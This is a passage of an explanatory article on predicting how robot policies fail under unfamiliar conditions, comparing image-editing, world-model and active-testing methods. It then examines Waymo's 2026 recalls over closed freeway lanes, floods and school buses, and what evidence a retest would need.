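The method guarantees only that a new image from nominal conditions has at most a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold, and this guarantee does not cover edited images. The method also sets the threshold so that the number of anomalies matches the number of failures, without checking whether the anomalous images came from the failed attempts.

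### Twelve changed conditions on a real arm

The test used an arm that picks objects off a table. A motion planner had produced more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and pink mat. Majumdar and colleagues trained two *diffusion policies* on these demonstrations. Such policies use a diffusion model to turn random noise into movements. The plain policy produces every movement this way, while the hybrid policy can also choose a point and let a conventional planner move the arm there. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 nominal trials.

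The twelve conditions were red, green or blue light; a red, green or blue tabletop; one of four distracting objects (two trash cans, a laptop and a candle); a person close to the table; and a change in the table's height. RoboART used up to 100 edited images for each condition. The researchers then ran each policy at least 20 times in each real condition, for more than 500 trials in total.

Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby barely affected it. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would matter much more than the person. The demonstrations had included many object positions on the table, so an engineer might reasonably have expected the policy to work at a new height.

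The table compares RoboART's predictions with the hardware results. The last two rows use real photographs from the start of the hardware trials instead of the edited images.

| | Hybrid policy | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in success rate, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error in success rate, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |

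The rankings are good evidence that the method works to some extent. With twelve unrelated conditions, a rank correlation of 0.7 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The conditions are partly related, though, since three are coloured lights and three are coloured tabletops.

The average errors are less impressive. Majumdar and colleagues write that an average error of 0.19 is roughly within the noise of 20 trials, but chance alone would produce only about 0.09. They also don't compare RoboART with a simple guess. If the true rates were spread evenly from 10% to 65%, predicting 37.5% every time would give an average error of 0.14, though a tester couldn't know that middle value in advance. Even so, an error of 0.19 is too large to decide whether a policy is reliable enough to use.

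The results also depend on the settings, such as how many neighbouring images to average. Across the 39 combinations the researchers report, the rank correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.79, and the main results use some of the best combinations. Somebody without hardware results wouldn't know which combination to pick. But 37 of the 39 gave a correlation above 0.5, so the ranking was almost always of some use. For the real photographs, the researchers also had to loosen the plain policy's anomaly threshold, because the standard one flagged most images.

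The image editor can't easily raise a table, so Majumdar and colleagues predicted the effect of a higher table by zooming in on that part of the image. Their published instruction for this edit also changes the mat's colour. If the real table kept its pink mat, the colour change may account for some of the predicted drop in performance.

Finally, they used the predictions to decide what new data to collect. They recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions for the hybrid policy: blue light, a blue tabletop and the changed table height. After further training on a mix of old and new data, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. It also succeeded two to five times as often under the other coloured lights and tabletops, for which they had collected no new data. They did not compare these results with training on 300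 new demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using RoboART to choose the conditions.

### When an unfamiliar scene is harmless

RoboART relies on anomalies to predict failures, but policies often succeed in unfamiliar conditions. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times on LIBERO-Spatial with changes such as moved cameras, new lighting and rewritten instructions. Its detector flagged 85% of the changed starting inputs and 6% of the normal ones. The policy still succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 rollouts, or 54%, whereas treating every flagged input as a failure would have predicted a success rate of about 15%.

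RoboART should do better than that because it sets its threshold from the policy's success rate, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained their detector only to separate changed inputs from normal ones. But any method that uses only the first image has no information about what the arm does next. When Zhu and colleagues added data from the first 60 movements, they could predict failure fairly well. A randomly chosen failed rollout had an 85% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one.

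*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) also compared anomalies with failures, on three simulated tasks and two real ones. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures a detector flags and the share of successes it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.50. Three detectors that used only the policy's observations averaged 0.61, 0.67 and 0.69. One of them raised a false alarm in about three quarters of successful rollouts.

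Römer and colleagues got 0.78 by raising an alarm only when the observations were unusual and the policy generated widely varying movements for the same observation. This works because a policy that can handle a new scene tends to generate consistent movements. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes a different remedy, in which a vision-language model discards anomalies that look harmless.

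These detectors' task is harder than RoboART's, which is to predict only an average over many attempts. If RoboART wrongly flags ten images from successful attempts and misses ten from failed ones, the predicted rate is still right. But the errors may not cancel in a new condition. A strange but harmless tablecloth could add many false alarms without adding any missed failures. Even so, *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that a similar comparison of embeddings can replace hardware success rates when engineers choose which data to collect.

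### Generating a video of the policy at work

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) simulates the whole attempt instead of judging its first image. It uses a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will change when the robot makes a given movement. The model is Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2, trained further on recordings of robots. Given an image and a sequence of planned arm positions, it generates the images that the robot's cameras would record.

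The simulation runs in a closed loop. The policy outputs about a second of movement, the simulator generates the resulting images, and the policy uses those images to choose its next movement. The robot has two arms and four cameras. The simulator generates all four views together as tiles of a single picture, which helps keep them consistent. After eight seconds, a person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

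To test a changed scene, the researchers edit the overhead image with a written instruction, much as RoboART does. A separate version of Veo then generates the other three views to match the edited image.

Choromanski and colleagues checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes in a compartment of a box. The nominal tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including rephrased instructions, spelling mistakes and other languages. The simulated success rates were lower than the real ones, but they correlated strongly with them and ranked the eight versions in nearly the right order.

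For the OOD tests, the researchers added a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or a new object for the robot to handle, and rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. They first compared these four changes on their best policy. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would harm performance the least and the new objects the most. Its success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.86 but were again too low. With only four changes, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

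They measured ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each condition, this measure finds the largest difference in real success rate from any condition that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across conditions. For example, if the simulator reverses two conditions with real success rates of 50% and 60% and ranks a third correctly, the measure is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. The result for the four changes was 0.06, so the simulator misordered or tied at least one pair, but only where the real difference was fairly small.

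They then compared five versions of the policy under each change. The predictions correlated strongly with the real results for cloths and toys. The versions were harder to rank with new objects because all of them did badly. In the videos, the robot went for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, which suggests why they did badly. This mistake resembles the wrong-object failures in LIBERO.

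### Testing for dangerous behaviour

A simulator can also run tests that would be dangerous on hardware. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to remove unsuitable ones. They kept only scenes where the danger depended on both the image and the instruction. They also left out obviously unsafe instructions, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject those without running the policy.

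In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the simulated robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

This shows that the simulator can find real hazards before anybody gets hurt. But Choromanski and colleagues present only selected examples. They don't report what share of the simulated hazards also occurred on the real robot, or what share of real hazards the simulator missed. A simulator run that finds no hazards therefore isn't evidence of any particular level of safety.

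### What each system leaves out

| | RoboART | Veo simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | First images of an attempt | Eight seconds of generated video |
| Heavier can that looks the same | Same prediction | Same starting image |
| Several cameras | Edits each view separately | Generates the views together |
| Contact between gripper and object | Leaves it out | Generates it, sometimes wrongly |
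| Judging success | Automatic | A person watches each video |

Neither system can account for a change in mass that isn't visible. If somebody replaces an empty can with a full one that looks identical, RoboART calculates the same score. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a physics simulator for such cases. The Veo simulator has the same problem because its inputs, images and planned arm positions, don't include the can's weight.

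RoboART edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so it can also give a trash can a different shape in each. The policy never receives such a mismatched pair on a real robot, so the pair's embedding might look strange even if a real trash can would be harmless. Edited lighting causes a similar problem because the shadows don't change as they would under a real lamp.

The Veo simulator avoids much of the camera problem, but it has to predict contact, which is hard with small objects. In one published example, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. A can that slips in a real gripper might stay put in the video, or it might slip only in the video. RoboART never simulates the grasp, so it doesn't make such errors, but it also can't detect a policy that approaches the can correctly and then drops it.

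### Conditions that are new to the video model as well

The cloths and toys in the Veo tests were mostly new to the policies, but Veo's original training data, a large collection of images and videos, probably included many similar things. The tests are therefore good evidence that Veo's broad training can help when a condition is missing only from the policy's training data, but much weaker evidence about conditions missing from Veo's as well. The OOD tests also left out camera moves and changes in table height, which were among the most damaging changes in tests on real arms.

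*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new policy that takes the robot into situations the familiar ones never reached.

Robot recordings can also bias a world model towards predicting success. Most demonstrations succeed, so the model has few examples of what happens when a gripper closes on nothing. *ProWorld* (2026) calls it *interaction hallucination* when a generated video turns a missed grasp into a successful lift. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists the tendency of video models to underpredict contact-dependent failures as a problem for future work.

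This optimism tends to make weak policies look closer to strong ones. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the line of best fit for an ordinary world model was

predicted rate = 0.919 × actual rate + 0.087.

An actual success rate of 10% would thus become about 18%, and one of 80% about 82%. *DreamTrue*'s own model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

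*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tested seven world models, not including Veo, near the point where a policy starts to fail. It used the RoboTwin simulator to find 60 pairs of similar conditions in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then ran the same policies in the world models. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

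Across all pairs, the best world model for each kind of change got the direction right only 69% of the time for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. When Zhang and colleagues reran the original simulator, its results matched the earlier ones in 95% to 100% of cases. The world models' average errors in the magnitude of the change were between 46 and 72 points.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that 95.2% of the predictions understated the change. That figure is partly a result of how they chose the pairs, because no prediction can overstate a drop from 100% to 0%. The large average errors and the predictions that got the direction of the change wrong are better evidence that these models can't locate the limits of a policy.

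Training on failures helps only partly. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the movements in successful demonstrations, ran them to see which ones failed, and trained existing world models on the results. On 484 failed sequences from LIBERO-Goal, a model trained only on the official data wrongly predicted success (a score above 0.5) for 80%. After training on verified failures, this fell to 30–43% across four runs. But in the run with the lowest share, the model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of the successful sequences, up from 31%.

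The improvement partly carried over to LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object. On the longer tasks, the model still couldn't distinguish failures from successes better than chance. On a physical arm, one retrained model's predictions looked like success for 10 of 30 failed attempts, compared with 27 of 30 for a model trained further on successes alone.

Some recent world models do much better on average. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions. But that model received the movements each policy had made on the real robot, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. The recorded movements can also reveal the outcome. For example, a robot that reaches for the same can twice probably missed it the first time.

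The Veo simulator, by contrast, underestimated success. A tester therefore can't assume that every generative model overestimates it, and needs some real trials to correct for a model's bias. The existing evidence supports using these models to compare policies with clearly different success rates and to find possible hazards to check on hardware, but not to decide how far a camera can move before the arm becomes unreliable.

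### Choosing the next hardware trial

If some hardware trials are unavoidable, testers can try to learn more from each one. The active evaluation method by Liao and colleagues at the University of Minnesota starts with 30 randomly chosen trials and fits a statistical model to the results. For every untested combination of object position, table height and camera view, the model predicts how far the robot will get with the task and how uncertain that prediction is. The software picks the most informative combination, a person runs that trial, and the software updates the model.

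One of the models they tried is a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. It measures the similarity of two conditions x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = σ² × exp(−Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²/ℓᵢ²),

where σ² is the overall variation in results and ℓᵢ is a length that the model learns for each factor. Suppose this length is 10 cm for the can's position. Two positions 5 cm apart then have a similarity of 0.78σ², and two positions 20 cm apart only 0.02σ². One trial is therefore informative about nearby positions but says almost nothing about the far side of the table.

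The best combination in their tests used four small neural networks, trained from different random starting points, and picked conditions where the networks disagreed. Suppose a task has a maximum score of 6. If two networks confidently predict 0 and the other two confidently predict 6, a trial will show which pair is wrong. If all four predict around 3 with low confidence, the result may just be hard to predict, so a trial is less useful.

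Liao and colleagues measured the savings by replaying the selection process on the stored results of their 2,331 real trials, which took about a minute each. Active selection typically needed 20 to 40% fewer than 100 trials to match the best accuracy that random selection reached within 100. On a measure that also rewards realistic estimates of uncertainty, active selection needed 50 to 65 fewer trials.

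At a minute per trial, 20 to 40 trials take only 20 to 40 minutes per task. The savings matter more when each trial is slow or risky. The count also excludes the time and effort of switching between conditions. A tester with a fixed list can do all the trials with one camera position before moving the camera, whereas active selection may require a different position every time. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues address this by weighing the information from a trial against the effort it takes.

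Some of the advantage may also come from the statistical model rather than the choice of trials, because Liao and colleagues tried active selection with several kinds of model but random selection only with a Gaussian process.

In their results, table height mattered less than object position or camera view, unlike in the RoboART test. This is probably because they had trained the policy on demonstrations recorded with the table 1 and 3 inches above a reference level, and the new height of 2 inches fell between those.

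Liao and colleagues also tested whether the predicted failures were good places to record new demonstrations by comparing them with the same number of failures observed during testing. When the task was to set a cup upright, demonstrations at the predicted failures raised the average score by 0.45 on a scale of 0 to 3, while demonstrations at the observed failures raised it by 0.61. Demonstrations at the observed failures also led to larger gains when the task was to put a block in a pot, even though the robot had been doing less badly in those conditions. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the results give reason to doubt that RoboART's three worst conditions were the best places to collect data.

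## Waymo's robotaxis and freeway construction zones

Once a company deploys robots in public, it can observe the conditions they meet. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities that have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But in 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo updated the software in June, but its cars entered closed lanes again in November.

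### The crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 90% of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The rates in the table are crashes per million miles, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
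|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

Even the 95% reduction, which is based on only three crashes, is too large to be due to chance. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it has too few miles for a significant result. Its total is still just below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated as the minimum.

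Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and they include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human crash rates come from police records and mileage statistics for the same counties. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Even without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, rather than 82%.

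Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. If wₐ is the share of Waymo's miles in area a, and hₐ is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

B = Σ wₐhₐ.

Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, the human benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 crashes per million miles. If people do only 30% of their driving downtown, their unadjusted average is 3.2, which would be an unfair benchmark for Waymo. Waymo doesn't make a similar correction for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

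Two other choices in the comparison matter more for the events of 2026. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to analyse separately, and it pools every software release. If one faulty release doubled the injury rate for 15 million miles, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.71.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The crash rate was 68% below the human rate overall, but only 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury crash rate was 81% below the human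 rate, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

This is good independent support for the record on ordinary streets, though IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. The data also end before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, a date given by Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

### Floods, ramp signs and cones

In a robotaxi recall, the company usually updates the cars' software or restricts where they may drive, without bringing them to a garage. It then describes the defect in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. The recall reports described here therefore give Waymo's own account of the causes.

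The first of the 2026 recalls concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo began restricting driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, as a stopgap while it worked on a final remedy. On 6 May it filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles.

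NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six Waymo cars that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane into lanes where construction was under way.

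Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. SFist (2026) reported that the pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. It came a day after Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

Waymo filed the construction-zone recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles, on 17 June. Its amended report of 2 July describes the remedy. The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made operational changes to keep cars out of planned closures and let remote staff help more if a car entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

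### Highway 101 and the police traffic break

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stopped Waymo's freeway driving in the state on 11 November, after less than 20 weeks. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones. That week, three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The spokesperson noted that this happened after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

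The DMV also cited a Waymo that appeared to try to get past a police *traffic break*, but a patrol car held it back. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) places the incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more highway patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody behind can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can clear debris or a crash (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

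A car that gets past a traffic break could reach people standing in the road because they believe the police have stopped traffic. With no sign or lane marking to follow, the driver has to work out from the patrol car's movements that they can't rely on the usual speed limit or on lanes that look open.

The June remedy may not have covered this situation. According to the recall report, the software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". A traffic break can happen on an open freeway with no cones, where that part of the fix would not apply. Similarly, robustness training in the robot arm tests helped mainly with the kinds of change it included.

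California's order applied to both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that by 18 November, Waymo had stopped freeway driving in all its other markets too.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day. The first is for cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The second is for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, Waymo had finished the update for hand-directed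 traffic on 6 November but was still working on the fix for closed lanes.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that robotaxis entered closed lanes 11 times, a figure missing from the Reuters report.

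Waymo says that the recalls are a standard part of its approach to safety, and that no collisions or injuries were reported from the closed-freeway events. It also says that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. Waymo restricted freeway driving on its own initiative in April and May, and in November it went further than California's order required.

### School buses after the fix

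Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the incident that led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025, a Waymo stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its other side. According to NHTSA's opening document, the car passed the extended arm near students getting off.

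On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo said it had updated every affected car by 17 November.

The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately from NHTSA, is examining incidents in Austin, including ones on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified, the total number of which is not public, came after the fix was complete.

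The fix may still have helped even though most of the violations came after it, because Waymo drove far more after the fix than before. Suppose its cars had committed 10 violations in 20 million miles before the fix and 30 in 150 million miles after it. Three quarters of the violations would have come after the fix, yet the rate would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2 per million miles. Violations per stopped school bus encountered would be a better measure, since cars meet very few stopped school buses at night or during the summer holidays.

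The later incidents show that the fix was incomplete, unless they had an unrelated cause. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the causes and whether the fix was adequate.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is weak evidence of improvement, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it, and schools were closed for part of that period. The number of violations per school bus encountered, counted from the cars' own recordings, would be much more convincing.

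### What crash rates per mile leave out

A crash rate averages over every situation the cars meet, so rare situations get very little weight, as low sun did in the earlier robot arm example.

Suppose that one mile in 100,000 is on the approach to a closed lane, and that Waymo's cars caused 1,000 injury crashes per million of those miles, about 265 times the human benchmark for ordinary driving. Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, and the published reduction would remain 82%. The actual comparison excludes freeways, so crashes at freeway closures don't affect it at all.

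Waymo's breakdown by type of crash is more informative than the single average. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the human benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with a predicted 169. But none of the categories covers work zones or school buses.

Driving into a closed lane also doesn't count toward the crash rate unless the car hits something. That is reasonable for measuring past harm, but it makes the crash rate a poor guide to risk. If 11 cars entered closed lanes independently and none had a collision, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The same driving error could kill a worker who steps out from behind a truck.

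Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so much lower than human drivers' if its cars couldn't handle many of the challenging situations that people handle. This is a fair argument for situations that a fleet driving millions of miles a week encounters often, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car. It is much weaker for closed freeway lanes, which the cars can handle badly without noticeably changing the average crash rate.

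Twelve of the 13 incidents in the June recall report happened on two days, five in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. All the cars run much the same software, so a cone layout that causes an error in one may cause errors in every Waymo that passes that night. One person's misreading of the cones doesn't carry over to other drivers, although a badly marked closure can mislead many people too.

This evidence doesn't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people at construction zones, because human drivers also enter closed lanes and the published comparison doesn't include how often they do. The average record still matters in deciding whether the cars should be on the road at all, since replacing them with human drivers on surface streets would probably lead to more injuries. Restricting them only on freeways avoids the known weakness and keeps that benefit. California DMV's *New Autonomous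 Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules, adopted in April, that authorise targeted limits of this kind. The rules also let police issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation, so some errors are now officially recorded even when there is no crash.

### Were closed lanes missing from the training data?

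Outsiders can't check whether these cases were out-of-distribution failures, because Waymo's recall reports don't include the number of closed lanes, floods or school buses in its training data. A situation that is rare on the road may still be common in the training data if engineers collected or simulated many examples of it.

The reports suggest that unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation. In Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs, as one would expect if their perception system had seen too few of them. But in the flood case, the car detected the water and still drove on. The school-bus recall describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then set off too early. In both of these cases, the software detected something relevant but responded in the wrong way.

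The recall report attributes the May incidents to software that put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If a car swerves between cones to keep away from a truck, training it on more pictures of cones may not help. Its engineers would need to change how it weighs the risk of entering a closed lane against the risk of staying near the truck.

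Waymo's engineers almost certainly knew about closed freeway lanes by November, because they had recordings of at least 13 entries into them. The closure near Burlingame may still have differed from the earlier ones in an important way, or the changed priorities may have been wrong for the traffic there. Nobody outside the company can tell without the recordings, the logs of what the software detected, and a description of the training data.

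### Waymo's tests before release

Waymo says it doesn't use its crash comparison to decide whether a new release is safe enough. It evaluates each candidate version of its hardware and software against acceptance criteria, using methods that cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. It also prepares a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo then uses the crash record to check whether this process worked.

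One of Waymo's tests compares how well the car avoids collisions with how well a model of an unimpaired human driver, with their eyes on the danger, avoids them. In another study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

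Both are demanding tests of collision avoidance, but a car could pass them and still enter an empty closed lane, because no collision follows. Waymo's summary doesn't list its test scenarios or pass marks, so it is unclear whether the tests left out freeway closures, or whether the cars passed in testing and then failed on the road. The second would be more worrying, because it would mean the tests were unrealistic.

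The June recall report has the same limitation. It describes the new software and gives the installation dates but includes no test results.

### What a retest would need to show

A useful scenario test would start from the recorded incidents and vary them. Testers could change the spacing of the cones, the position of the signs, the lighting, the speed of nearby traffic and whether a truck is crowding the car towards the closed lane. They should try these changes separately and together, since robot arms often passed tests with a single change but failed when changes were combined. They should count every entry into a closed lane, whether or not the car hit anything, and record the car's speed and how long it took to leave.

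The old software should run in the same scenes as the new. If the old software never enters a closed lane in the simulator, the simulator isn't reproducing the fault, and a perfect result for the new software is very little evidence that the fix works. If the old version fails in 60 of 300 scenes and the new one in none, the fix has clearly changed something.

Some of the scenes must also be new to the engineers. A fix that works on the 13 known entries may fit only those layouts, just as a robot policy can overfit to the starting positions in a benchmark. Seven cars driving through the same set of cones would count as one scene.

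Waymo's remedy combined better recognition of closures with better advance information about planned ones, and a retest should test the two separately. A car whose map already marks a closure can avoid it without recognising the cones, so the retest should also include closures missing from the map, such as when crews close a lane at short notice after a crash.

The number of test scenes needed depends on how many closures the fleet meets. By the rule of three, 300 varied closures without an entry would put the failure rate below about 1%. If the fleet met 1,000 closures a week, that could still mean ten entries a week. Lowering that limit to one a week would take about 3,000 test closures without an entry, and would work only if the test closures resembled the real ones.

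A fix can also cause new problems. A car that gives construction zones more priority might brake hard for cones stored on the shoulder, or stop in a live freeway lane because it misclassifies the road ahead as closed. Testers would need to drive it along open lanes near stray cones and parked work trucks, and repeat the older tests for floods, school buses and traffic police. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking and immobilised vehicles, which should help reveal whether a fix has made the cars overcautious.

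After the cars return to freeways, the evidence has to include the closures they handle correctly. Entering 13 closures out of 100 encountered would be a severe fault, while entering 13 out of 100,000 might be better than human drivers manage. Waymo's recall reports give the number of entries but not the number of encounters, so they can't show whether the June fix reduced the failure rate, or by how much.
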